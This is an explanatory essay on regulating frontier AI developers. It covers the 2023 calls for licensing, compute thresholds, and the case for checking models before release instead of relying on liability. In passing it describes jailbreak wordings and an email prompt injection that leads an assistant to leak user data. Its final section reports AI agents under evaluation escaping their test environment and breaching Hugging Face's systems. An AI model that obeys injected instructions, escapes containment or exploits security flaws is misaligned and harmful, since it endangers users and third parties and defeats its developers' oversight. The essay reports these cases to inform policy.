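# Calls to regulate frontier AI, and how to govern a new lab before binding rules exist

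## What is a frontier AI developer, and what rules bound one in 2023?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can answer questions, write software and help with research. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people in the field usually call them labs. In 2023 company heads, researchers and US senators called on governments to license these developers, or at least to check their models before release. New labs were starting up in the same months, and no such rule applied to them. It was unclear what form a binding rule should take, and what could hold a new lab to its safety promises until one existed.

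### Foundation models and the frontier

A foundation model learns from broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the most familiar example. They learn to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, and the same model can then translate, summarise or write code. This breadth makes regulation by sector awkward. A medical regulator can examine software that reads X-rays, but no single regulator is responsible for a model that does some work in medicine, law and chemistry.

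*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) supplied the definition that most of the later debate uses. It defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented force, and evading human control through deception. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the industry helped define what governments might regulate.

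The definition includes models that "could" have dangerous capabilities. If it covered only models that do have them, a regulator would need the results of the safety tests to know whether the duty to run those tests applied. Anderljung and colleagues wanted duties to begin earlier, because abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow and users keep finding new ones after release. For example, asking a language model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers markedly. The researchers did not think the models on the market in 2023 were yet dangerous in this sense, but they proposed that regulators assume the next generation might be. Such a rule will catch some models that turn out to be harmless, and they conceded that their wording was too imprecise to put into law as it stood.

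Toner and Fist, who ran a series of workshops on the subject for two Washington think tanks, pointed out that "frontier" can mean two things. It can mean models at today's cutting edge, which moves as the field advances, or any model above a fixed level of risk, which will in time include models far behind the cutting edge. They thought the moving definition was more workable. The choice matters a good deal for a new lab, because one that reproduces the leading model of two years ago meets the fixed definition but not the moving one.

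### Training compute

Since nobody can tell from a model's design how dangerous it will be, lawmakers have looked for something they can count in advance. They settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which differ from FLOP per second, a measure of a chip's speed.

For most language models the estimate needs only two numbers: the parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the training tokens, which are the word fragments it learns from. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain where the formula comes from. Passing one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter. Working backwards from the error, to find out how each parameter should change,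 costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations for each parameter and each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists exactly this figure for Meta's Llama-3-70B, and about 2.2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4. For the larger Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the shortcut differed from a detailed count by only about 6 per cent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose their method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

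Two thresholds for training compute come up often. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the government. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example falls below both thresholds, and GPT-4 falls between them.

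Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend a training compute threshold only as a first filter. Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and a threshold spares small firms because large amounts of compute are expensive. But compute tracks risk only crudely. As algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same ability, and refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Heim and Koessler argue that crossing the threshold should lead a regulator to examine a model, and that tests of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs.

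### Open weights and internal deployment

Most labs sell access to a model that stays on servers under their control, so they can change it or switch it off. A lab that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters, which it cannot then recall. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Weights can also spread after a restricted release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and Anderljung and colleagues record that within a week users had posted copies on several websites. They call open release an important public good in general, because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models, and they want more restraint only for frontier models.

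Internal deployment is at the other extreme. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Internal versions can be riskier than public ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and systems that can modify a company's code or launch training runs.

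Outsiders see very little of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, still describes external oversight as limited, while developers increasingly use their best models to automate AI research. A rule that takes effect at public release does not cover internal deployment, and it may not cover a lab at all if the lab plans no product for years.

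### The ladder of controls

Governments can control a developer more or less tightly. The main options run from weakest to strongest as follows.

| Control | What the developer has to do | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep a public promise that no statute requires | Nothing directly |
| Disclosure | Publish specified information or hand it to officials | Penalise silence or falsehood |
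| Registration | Tell a regulator about itself or a training run | Penalise failure to register |
| Mandatory testing | Complete required tests before release | Penalise release without tests |
| Licence | Obtain permission before training or release | Refuse, set conditions or withdraw permission |

The large step is the last one. A developer that has disclosed, registered and tested still decides for itself whether to release the model. Under a licence the government decides. (If a testing rule includes a pass mark that the model must reach before release, it is a licence in all but name.)

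Anderljung and colleagues and Toner and Fist all favoured regulation, but neither group was asking for licensing immediately. Anderljung and colleagues thought that self-regulation would help to build standards but would probably not suffice for frontier models. They reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could impose burdens disproportionate to their risks. Toner and Fist were more cautious about the timetable. They considered a register the one measure the US government could adopt immediately. It might record a model's training compute, its basic design, its test results and the developer's security practices. Mandatory tests seemed premature to them because experts had not agreed on which tests to run, and they thought licences for training would be difficult to implement at that point.

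Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, is separate from this ladder. Courts enforce it after the harm occurs, usually because a victim sues, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. That incentive depends on the victim being able to prove what caused the harm and on the company having enough money to pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it could not cover the damage. A large enough catastrophe might make any company judgment-proof, and less damage would be enough for a young one.

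### The law in mid-2023

In mid-2023, no statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom dealt specifically with frontier models. A company training a model larger than GPT-4 did not have to notify anyone, run any particular test or ask permission.

General law applied to frontier AI developers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices, which would include lying to customers about a product's safety. People who suffered harm could sue for negligence or over a defective product, although courts had hardly begun to work out how those doctrines apply to a language model's output. Export controls, which the government had tightened in October 2022, limited sales of advanced chips to China but did not restrict what an American company could train on such chips. Beyond this, the federal government offered guidance.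 Anderljung and colleagues mention a voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and another agency's request for comments on how to check AI systems.

The EU was closest to a binding law. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and by June 2023 the European Parliament had settled its own version, which would create an AI Office. Negotiators reached agreement only in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. European data protection law already applied to AI companies, and Italy's privacy regulator used it to stop ChatGPT from operating there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The regulator was concerned about personal data and the age of users, and it had no mandate to examine whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

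In March 2023, the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out policy but did not legally bind companies. It left AI to existing regulators, each within its own field, and proposed a central function in government to monitor how well the arrangement worked.

### Why a new lab is a separate problem

A new lab is a recently founded developer with capital and staff but little or no revenue, no released frontier model and no safety record. Three examples from 2023 are Inflection AI, Mistral AI and xAI. Inflection, which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had helped start in 2022, was raising very large sums. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris that spring, and Elon Musk announced xAI in July.

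Outsiders can compare an established lab's promises with its conduct. OpenAI, for example, had by then published a long document on the risks of GPT-4, and critics could argue about whether the company had done enough. A new lab has published no such document. Its founders may have well-known careers, as these did, but a career at one company is weak evidence of how someone will behave when running another.

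The lack of revenue weakens several of the usual pressures. The lab has no customers who could leave in protest, and a fine set as a share of turnover would come to almost nothing. Its investors' money is still at stake, and a lab with a billion dollars in the bank can pay for ordinary harms, but not for the severe ones that define frontier AI.

Meanwhile the founders make decisions that later managers will find hard to undo. They choose the company's legal form, who holds the votes, what investors may demand in return, and whether to publish model weights. No regulator is watching at this stage, and a compute threshold would not bring the lab to a regulator's attention, because the lab has not yet trained anything large.

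That stage can be short. xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues, a year after the company's public launch. Each chip can theoretically perform close to 10^15 operations per second, and training runs typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of that speed. At 40 per cent, such a cluster would finish training the 70-billion-parameter example above in under two days and pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn a proposal into a law in force.

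Finally, new labs are often left out when governments and companies negotiate commitments. In July 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies. These included Inflection, a young company, but not xAI or Mistral, so the commitments did not bind those two.

By December 2026, legislators had filled part of this gap. California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and since August the European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The United States still had no federal statute on frontier models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, as still under revision.

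## Who called for regulation in 2023, and what did each ask for?

In 2023 OpenAI head Sam Altman, the president of Microsoft, and two US senators from opposing parties all spoke in favour of licensing advanced AI. They did not all mean the same thing by licensing, and Altman gave several versions of it in one morning. Google and IBM also wanted regulation but preferred to leave it to existing agencies.

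### What a licence would cover

Much of the confusion came from people using "licence" for three different permissions. A company licence allows an organisation to develop frontier models at all, much as a banking licence allows a firm to take deposits. A training licence allows one training run. Release approval allows a developer to put one finished model on the market, much as drug approval allows a company to sell one medicine.

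For a new lab, the difference is mostly timing. It would need a company licence before doing any serious work and a training licence before its first large run, but it might not need release approval for years, if ever. However, a regulator who decides when a lab is founded can examine only its people and plans, without the test results that would be available by the time of release.

### The pause letter and an early call for licences

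The first widely noticed call of the year was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked all labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (The Decoder, *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*), and their number eventually passed 31,000.

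The signatories asked for shared safety protocols rather than licences. Labs and independent experts would write the protocols during the pause, and outside experts would audit them. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", though it is hard to see how any lab could have shown that about a large language model in 2023. The signatories made more practical requests of governments, including new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, a certification system, and liability for the harm AI causes.

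Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrowed the request. The pause would not apply to products already on the market or to most AI research, and would affect only a very small group of developers. Training compute could define "more powerful than GPT-4". A new lab could therefore have kept working until it caught up with GPT-4, which in early 2023 would have taken most new labs more than six months.

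No lab is known to have paused because of the letter. Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he rejected a pause of fixed length. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to meet before training.

In April, Jason Matheny told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the US needed a licensing regime for powerful models and the compute behind them. Matheny headed the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. Under his proposal, developers would have to give security guarantees before deployment. He also wanted the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, which would have restricted open weights. Few of the later proposals dealt with open weights so directly.

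### The Senate hearing of 16 May

The best-known calls came at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI field's claims. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces their statements and the hearing transcript.

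Altman made his request in two versions. In the written one, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a capability threshold. This wording leaves open whether the government could refuse permission, since only a licence would allow that. He also wanted companies to test their models before release and publish the results, and a broad group of experts to write and update the standards. His written recommendations do not mention a new agency.

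Altman went further at the hearing, when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. He first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He then asked for safety standards that would require a model to pass tests before deployment, such as tests of whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. Finally, he asked for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

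This bundle mixes different permissions. An "effort" could be a company or a single training project, and a test that a model must pass before deployment amounts to release approval. Senator Lindsey Graham had a company licence in mind. He compared AI with nuclear power plants and said an agency should be able to put a developer out of business by withdrawing its licence. Altman agreed that the agency should have this power.

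Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold would lie. Altman thought a threshold based on training compute would be the easiest to write, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred one based on what a model can do, such as change people's behaviour or beliefs, or help create novel biological agents. Start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do at the time. By that description, GPT-4 would probably not have needed a licence.

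Marcus asked for something closer to drug regulation. A developer would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and independent scientists would review it before the product was released to a very large number of people. A monitoring agency would then track the product after release and could order it withdrawn. Marcus had signed the March letter, but he told Hawley that he had done so in spirit and did not think it necessary to stop training GPT-5. He wanted instead to hold back deployment to something like a hundred million people. A company might first release a model to one million or ten million people and find the problems there.

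This is the clearest request for release approval from the hearing. It suits the harms Marcus spoke about most, such as misinformation and bad medical advice, because they grow with the number of users. It is less suited to the dangers in the definition of frontier AI, because a single user could do great damage with a model that can help make a biological weapon. Even a trial release to a million people would be risky for such a model.

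Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted to regulate uses of AI and opposed regulating the technology itself. IBM called this approach "precision regulation". The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, such as decisions on credit, employment or housing. For those uses, companies would have to assess the impact of their systems, test for bias and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. When Graham pressed her on whether there should be a new agency, she said she did not think so. Asked about licences, she said "some of them potentially, yes". Senator Cory Booker later questioned her, and she agreed that one could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

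Hirono raised the main objection to IBM's approach, which is that a regulator cannot sort general-purpose models by use because the same tool that writes a joke can also help with election fraud. The approach also fits new labs poorly, because a lab with no customers has no uses to regulate. IBM did want developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data, but its proposal would let such a lab train a model of any size without asking permission.

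Hawley was skeptical of agencies because he thought they usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. He proposed a federal right for people harmed by AI to sue its makers. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, although he did not want to rule out litigation. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but companies would outmaneuver any that lacked money and scientific expertise.

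### OpenAI and Microsoft fill in the details

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, for future systems dramatically more capable than AGI. Such a body could inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed its system. They suggested that companies could first adopt some of these rules voluntarily and that individual countries could follow. They also raised the possibility of an agreed annual limit on how fast the most advanced systems improve.

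In the post, OpenAI also wrote that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. This agrees with what Altman had told Hirono. OpenAI was not asking the government to license ChatGPT, though some newspaper readers in May 2023 may have concluded that it was.

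Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, set out its plan on 25 May in *Governing AI* (2023). The plan divides AI into three layers. Existing laws and regulators would cover most applications. Highly capable foundation models would come under new rules and licences, preferably from a new agency. Operators of the data centres that train and run those models would have their own obligations.

The plan is strictest where AI controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid or the water supply. Operators would have to build in "safety brakes" that could stop or override the system, and the government would make sure that operators tested the brakes regularly. These systems could run only in licensed data centres, so that someone outside the system could also apply the brakes. Microsoft borrowed another idea from banking, where firms must verify their customers' identities and watch for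 suspicious transactions. Developers of powerful models would have to know which cloud their models ran on, and for sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with customers would have to know who they were.

Press reports sometimes blurred the different kinds of permission being proposed. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) correctly reported that Microsoft wanted licences for models and for data centres. CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI* said that Altman and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, both wanted a licensing regime to govern AI companies. In remarks that appear in GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*, Smith said that the agency should learn about a model's testing before anyone deployed the model, a check at release. He left the agency to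 define which models were powerful enough to be covered.

Smith made one proposal that did not depend on Congress. According to CyberScoop, he wanted an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy AI services only from firms that followed principles of responsible use. This would put some pressure on companies that sell to the government, but it would not affect a new lab with nothing to sell.

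### From Google's comment to the Senate framework

In June the US Commerce Department was collecting comments on how to hold AI systems to account. Google opposed a "Department of AI" in its comment. It proposed that existing regulators each oversee AI in their own field, with advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards. This was close to IBM's position and to the British white paper of that spring. In its own comment, OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future, highly capable foundation models. It mentioned a licence to create such a model, which would cover training and so go further than a check at release.

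Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appeared before Blumenthal's subcommittee in July. He wanted new models to pass demanding safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government national security experts. He compared AI models with cars and aeroplanes, but admitted that the science of testing AI was much less developed.

Blumenthal and Hawley published their own framework in September. It would have created an independent oversight body and required companies to hold a licence if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. The framework also included the right to sue that Hawley had proposed in May, and it would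 have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

The senators' framework would have required companies to hold a licence, and it gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would require one. Altman also used the word "licensing", but his threshold was meant for later and more capable systems, so the senators were asking for considerably more than he was. Their framework would have covered a new lab once it set out to build a model like GPT-4, however small its staff or revenue.

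On the day Smith testified about the senators' framework, Microsoft welcomed it in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). The company found many of its own principles in the text and hoped the senators would add more about the opportunities of AI, especially for improving government services. Smith (2023) also told the subcommittee that the countries that adopt a new technology most widely often do better than those that invent it. Congress did not turn the framework into law.

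The following day, Musk and other technology executives met senators behind closed doors in Washington. He told reporters afterwards that it was important to have a referee for AI. The comparison shows that he wanted someone outside the companies to oversee them, but not what a lab would need permission to do. By then Musk was running a new lab, xAI, which he had announced less than four months after the March letter.

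### Where the same speakers stand in 2026

Altman's position changed the most. In 2023 he asked for tests that a model must pass before deployment, and an agency that enforces such tests is giving prior approval. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the EU and adopt a heavy-handed process of prior approval for AI, and Altman said it would be disastrous. The question was leading, and he could have said that he had only ever wanted such checks for a few future systems, but he did not repeat his 2023 request.

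Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. This moved the company back towards its 2023 position, though perhaps only part of the way. Mandatory rules can range from a duty to publish information to a full licence, and a company can support mandatory disclosure while still objecting to licensing.

Anthropic has been more consistent. Its June 2026 proposal was modeled on aviation testing, a comparison Amodei had already made in 2023. Musk proposed in July 2026 that rival labs should review one another's work. Competitors have the expertise that Blumenthal feared an agency would lack, and they have a strong incentive to look for faults. But they also have reasons to delay a rival, or to go easy on it in the hope of the same treatment.

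The Future of Life Institute now asks for much more than a pause. It had moved towards licensing in October 2023, in a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and strong public support. The institute counts more than 134,000 signatures on that statement, about four times as many as on the 2023 pause letter. In February 2026 its president, Max Tegmark, argued that people's safety must not depend on a company's internal policy and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

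| Speaker | Request in 2023 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and OpenAI | An agency that licenses efforts above a capability threshold and can withdraw the licence; required tests; independent audits | Altman called prior approval disastrous in May 2025; OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026 |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Safety tests that a model must pass before release | Testing modelled on aviation |
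| Musk | A six-month pause (March); a "referee" (September) | Review by rival labs |
| Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause, new regulators and tracking of compute | A prohibition on superintelligence until strict conditions are met; limits written into law |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Company licences from an independent oversight body; a right to sue | The Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in 2025 |

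President Trump rejected guardrails for AI in September 2026. Axios reported his view that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. A federal licensing law would need his signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress to override his veto.

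## Why check a model before release instead of punishing harm afterwards?

Most companies can sell a new product without government approval, and liability gives them a reason to be careful. Supporters of regulation want frontier models checked before release because some harms from them might be too large or too hard to reverse for a court to put right, and because a company that could not pay for such harm has too little reason to prevent it.

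### Three problems with frontier models

Anderljung and colleagues start from three problems, each of which is a reason for a different duty. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread quickly.

As developers add compute and data, a model's overall error rate falls smoothly, but particular skills can improve suddenly. The known examples are harmless, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers suspect that the jumps only appear because of all-or-nothing tests, which give a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer. But even if skills improve smoothly, a model can still surprise its developer after release. Customers can retrain it on their own data or connect it to tools such as search engines, which can give it abilities that the developer never tested. Years after GPT-3's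 release, a user found a nonsense word that made it malfunction.

This supports a duty to test. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to look for dangerous capabilities during training and right after it, with help from outside experts, and to repeat a lighter version of the assessment after release, perhaps every three months. No developer can test everything a general-purpose model might do, so a model that passes may still have dangerous capabilities that the testers didn't find.

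Misuse is a separate difficulty, because a developer may know exactly what a model can do and still fail to control how people use it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the user's private data to the attacker. Often a developer can't tell from a request whether the user intends harm, because a company and a propagandist may ask for the same persuasive paragraph.

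A model's safeguards should match its test results. For a model with some dangerous uses, Anderljung and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities, limiting how customers can retrain the model, watching for abuse, and being able to withdraw it quickly. If the developer cannot be confident enough that safeguards will reduce a severe risk, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

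A court can award damages after a model causes harm, but it cannot recall copies that have already spread. Models spread because they are expensive to train but cheap to run, so far more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one. Competitors also catch up. DeepMind had a language model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it, and outside researchers published an equivalent of DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 after two years. Thieves could get a model even sooner by stealing it before its release.

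Anderljung and colleagues want some duties to begin during development. A developer might have to protect its models from theft, assess risks before a training run and keep a register of incidents. Staff and paid testers use a model before the public does, and the developer may never release some models. American law already regulates some research this way. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything.

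The argument for checking models before release depends on assumptions its proponents were unsure of. If millions of people could one day afford to train a frontier model, controls on a handful of developers would achieve little, and governments might do better to regulate uses and strengthen defences. The argument also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which nobody knew in 2023.

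### A precaution that a lab would skip

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

The ability to pay matters most for new labs. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. In the same way, a lab would treat a liability larger than its assets like one equal to them.

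Suppose that a lab's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $50 million would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. (These are made-up figures.) The precaution reduces the expected harm from $200 million to $100 million, so society gains $100 million for $50 million. The lab makes a different calculation, because it cannot lose more than it has:

expected liability = chance of the harm × the smaller of the harm and the lab's assets

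| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected liability of a lab with $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected liability of a lab with $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The lab with $1 billion would spend $50 million on the precaution to save $5 million, so it doesn't take it. The lab with $20 billion would save $100 million, so it does, even if its managers are no more virtuous. The break-even point is $10 billion, because half a per cent of that is $50 million. Two labs could therefore train the same model, with the same risks, and the one with less money, often the newer one, would have less reason to make it safe.

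A lab can lose more than its cash. If investors value a new lab at $30 billion, an accident that ruins it costs its owners $30 billion on paper, even though the victims could never collect that money, so the lab might take the precaution after all. The argument is therefore strongest for new labs with modest valuations, and for harms so large that no company could pay for them. If the harm were $2 trillion instead of $20 billion, the precaution would be worth $10 billion to society, but the lab with $20 billion would still pay no more than $100 million for it.

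Victims also have to sue and win. If they could prove only half the time that the model caused their losses, the richer lab's saving would fall to $50 million, which is no more than the precaution costs.

The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, so a lab that takes the precaution avoids liability entirely. Shavell shows that this gives companies a stronger incentive. The lab with $1 billion would now save $10 million, which is still far too little, but the break-even point would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. However, a court would have to know that a careful lab would have taken this precaution, and frontier AI has few settled standards.

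*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes an exception, which is that a company unable to pay for an accident may sometimes be too careful. Money it spends on safety is money its victims would otherwise take after an accident, so safety costs the company slightly less than it appears to. In the example, this discount is worth about $250,000 and does not change the decision. The paper also argues that the exception never arises when a precaution reduces only the size of the harm and not its probability.

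### Liability, insurance and sector regulators

One advantage of liability is that it lets a lab choose its own precautions. The lab knows more about its model than an official does, and an official may order the wrong precaution. Liability is also cheaper to enforce. Shavell explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that a court examines a company's conduct only if harm occurs, whereas a regulator normally has to check even when nothing has gone wrong. This cost advantage is weaker for frontier AI than for road traffic, because a regulator would have only a few developers to check.

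To deal with labs that could not pay for a catastrophe, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The lab would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money. The proposal works only if smaller accidents come first and someone can sue over them.

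The law could also require labs to buy insurance. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $200 million without the precaution and $100 million with it. The lab with $1 billion would not buy this cover voluntarily, because its expected liability without insurance is only $10 million. If cover were compulsory and the insurer could verify the precaution, the lab would spend $50 million on the precaution to save $100 million on its premium. But if the insurer could not verify it, the premium would be the same whether or not the lab took the precaution. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance might then make a company less careful than it would be without insurance, because its own assets would no longer be at risk.

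Like a regulator, an insurer would therefore need access to the model, good tests and people who could interpret the results. The insurer would also have to price a kind of disaster for which it has no past claims. Insurance can move the checking from the government to a private company, but someone still has to check before the harm occurs.

A law could instead require companies to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this would exclude companies that could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst case. In the example, a minimum of $20 billion would ensure that any lab allowed to operate could pay, but it would bar the lab with $1 billion however careful it was.

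Under regulation alone, a lab that follows every rule still imposes the remaining risk on other people, which is $100 million of expected harm in the example. Without liability, the lab pays nothing for that risk, so it may start projects whose dangers outweigh their benefits. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that either method can turn out better, and that society generally gains from using both.

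Some companies might even prefer rules. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that courts make errors, and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage firms from entering a market. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that uncertainty if companies that comply face smaller penalties or, in some situations, none. A new lab might welcome this arrangement, but it would be bad for the public while experts still disagree about which tests are worth requiring, because the lab could pass a bad test and owe nothing to the people its model harms.

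Google and IBM preferred to rely mainly on existing regulators. Anderljung and colleagues agree that rules for particular sectors are valuable, and they want companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. But a regulator of banks or hospitals can't supervise a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to attack them.

### Those who thought the danger speculative

Other critics rejected the premise that future models might be dangerous enough to need special rules. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that the pause letter distracted people from present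 harms, such as overreliance on inaccurate tools and the concentration of power in a few companies.

LeCun's comparison is a good reason not to write detailed design rules too early. It is less persuasive against a duty to test, because testing is how a developer would discover that the danger had arrived. But the same argument could justify tests for any imagined danger, so supporters of regulation eventually have to produce evidence. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty. They wanted regulators to be ready before the largest risks appeared, but also to wait until they understood those risks well enough to reduce them.

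### Cybersecurity: an escape during testing

The best evidence for their premise so far comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) described this as a security incident "during model evaluation". *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that several models were running with reduced safeguards, and that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to publish. A check at public release would have come too late to prevent the breach, and would never have applied to the internal model.

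CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much about alignment (getting a model to do what its developer intends) as about security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments.

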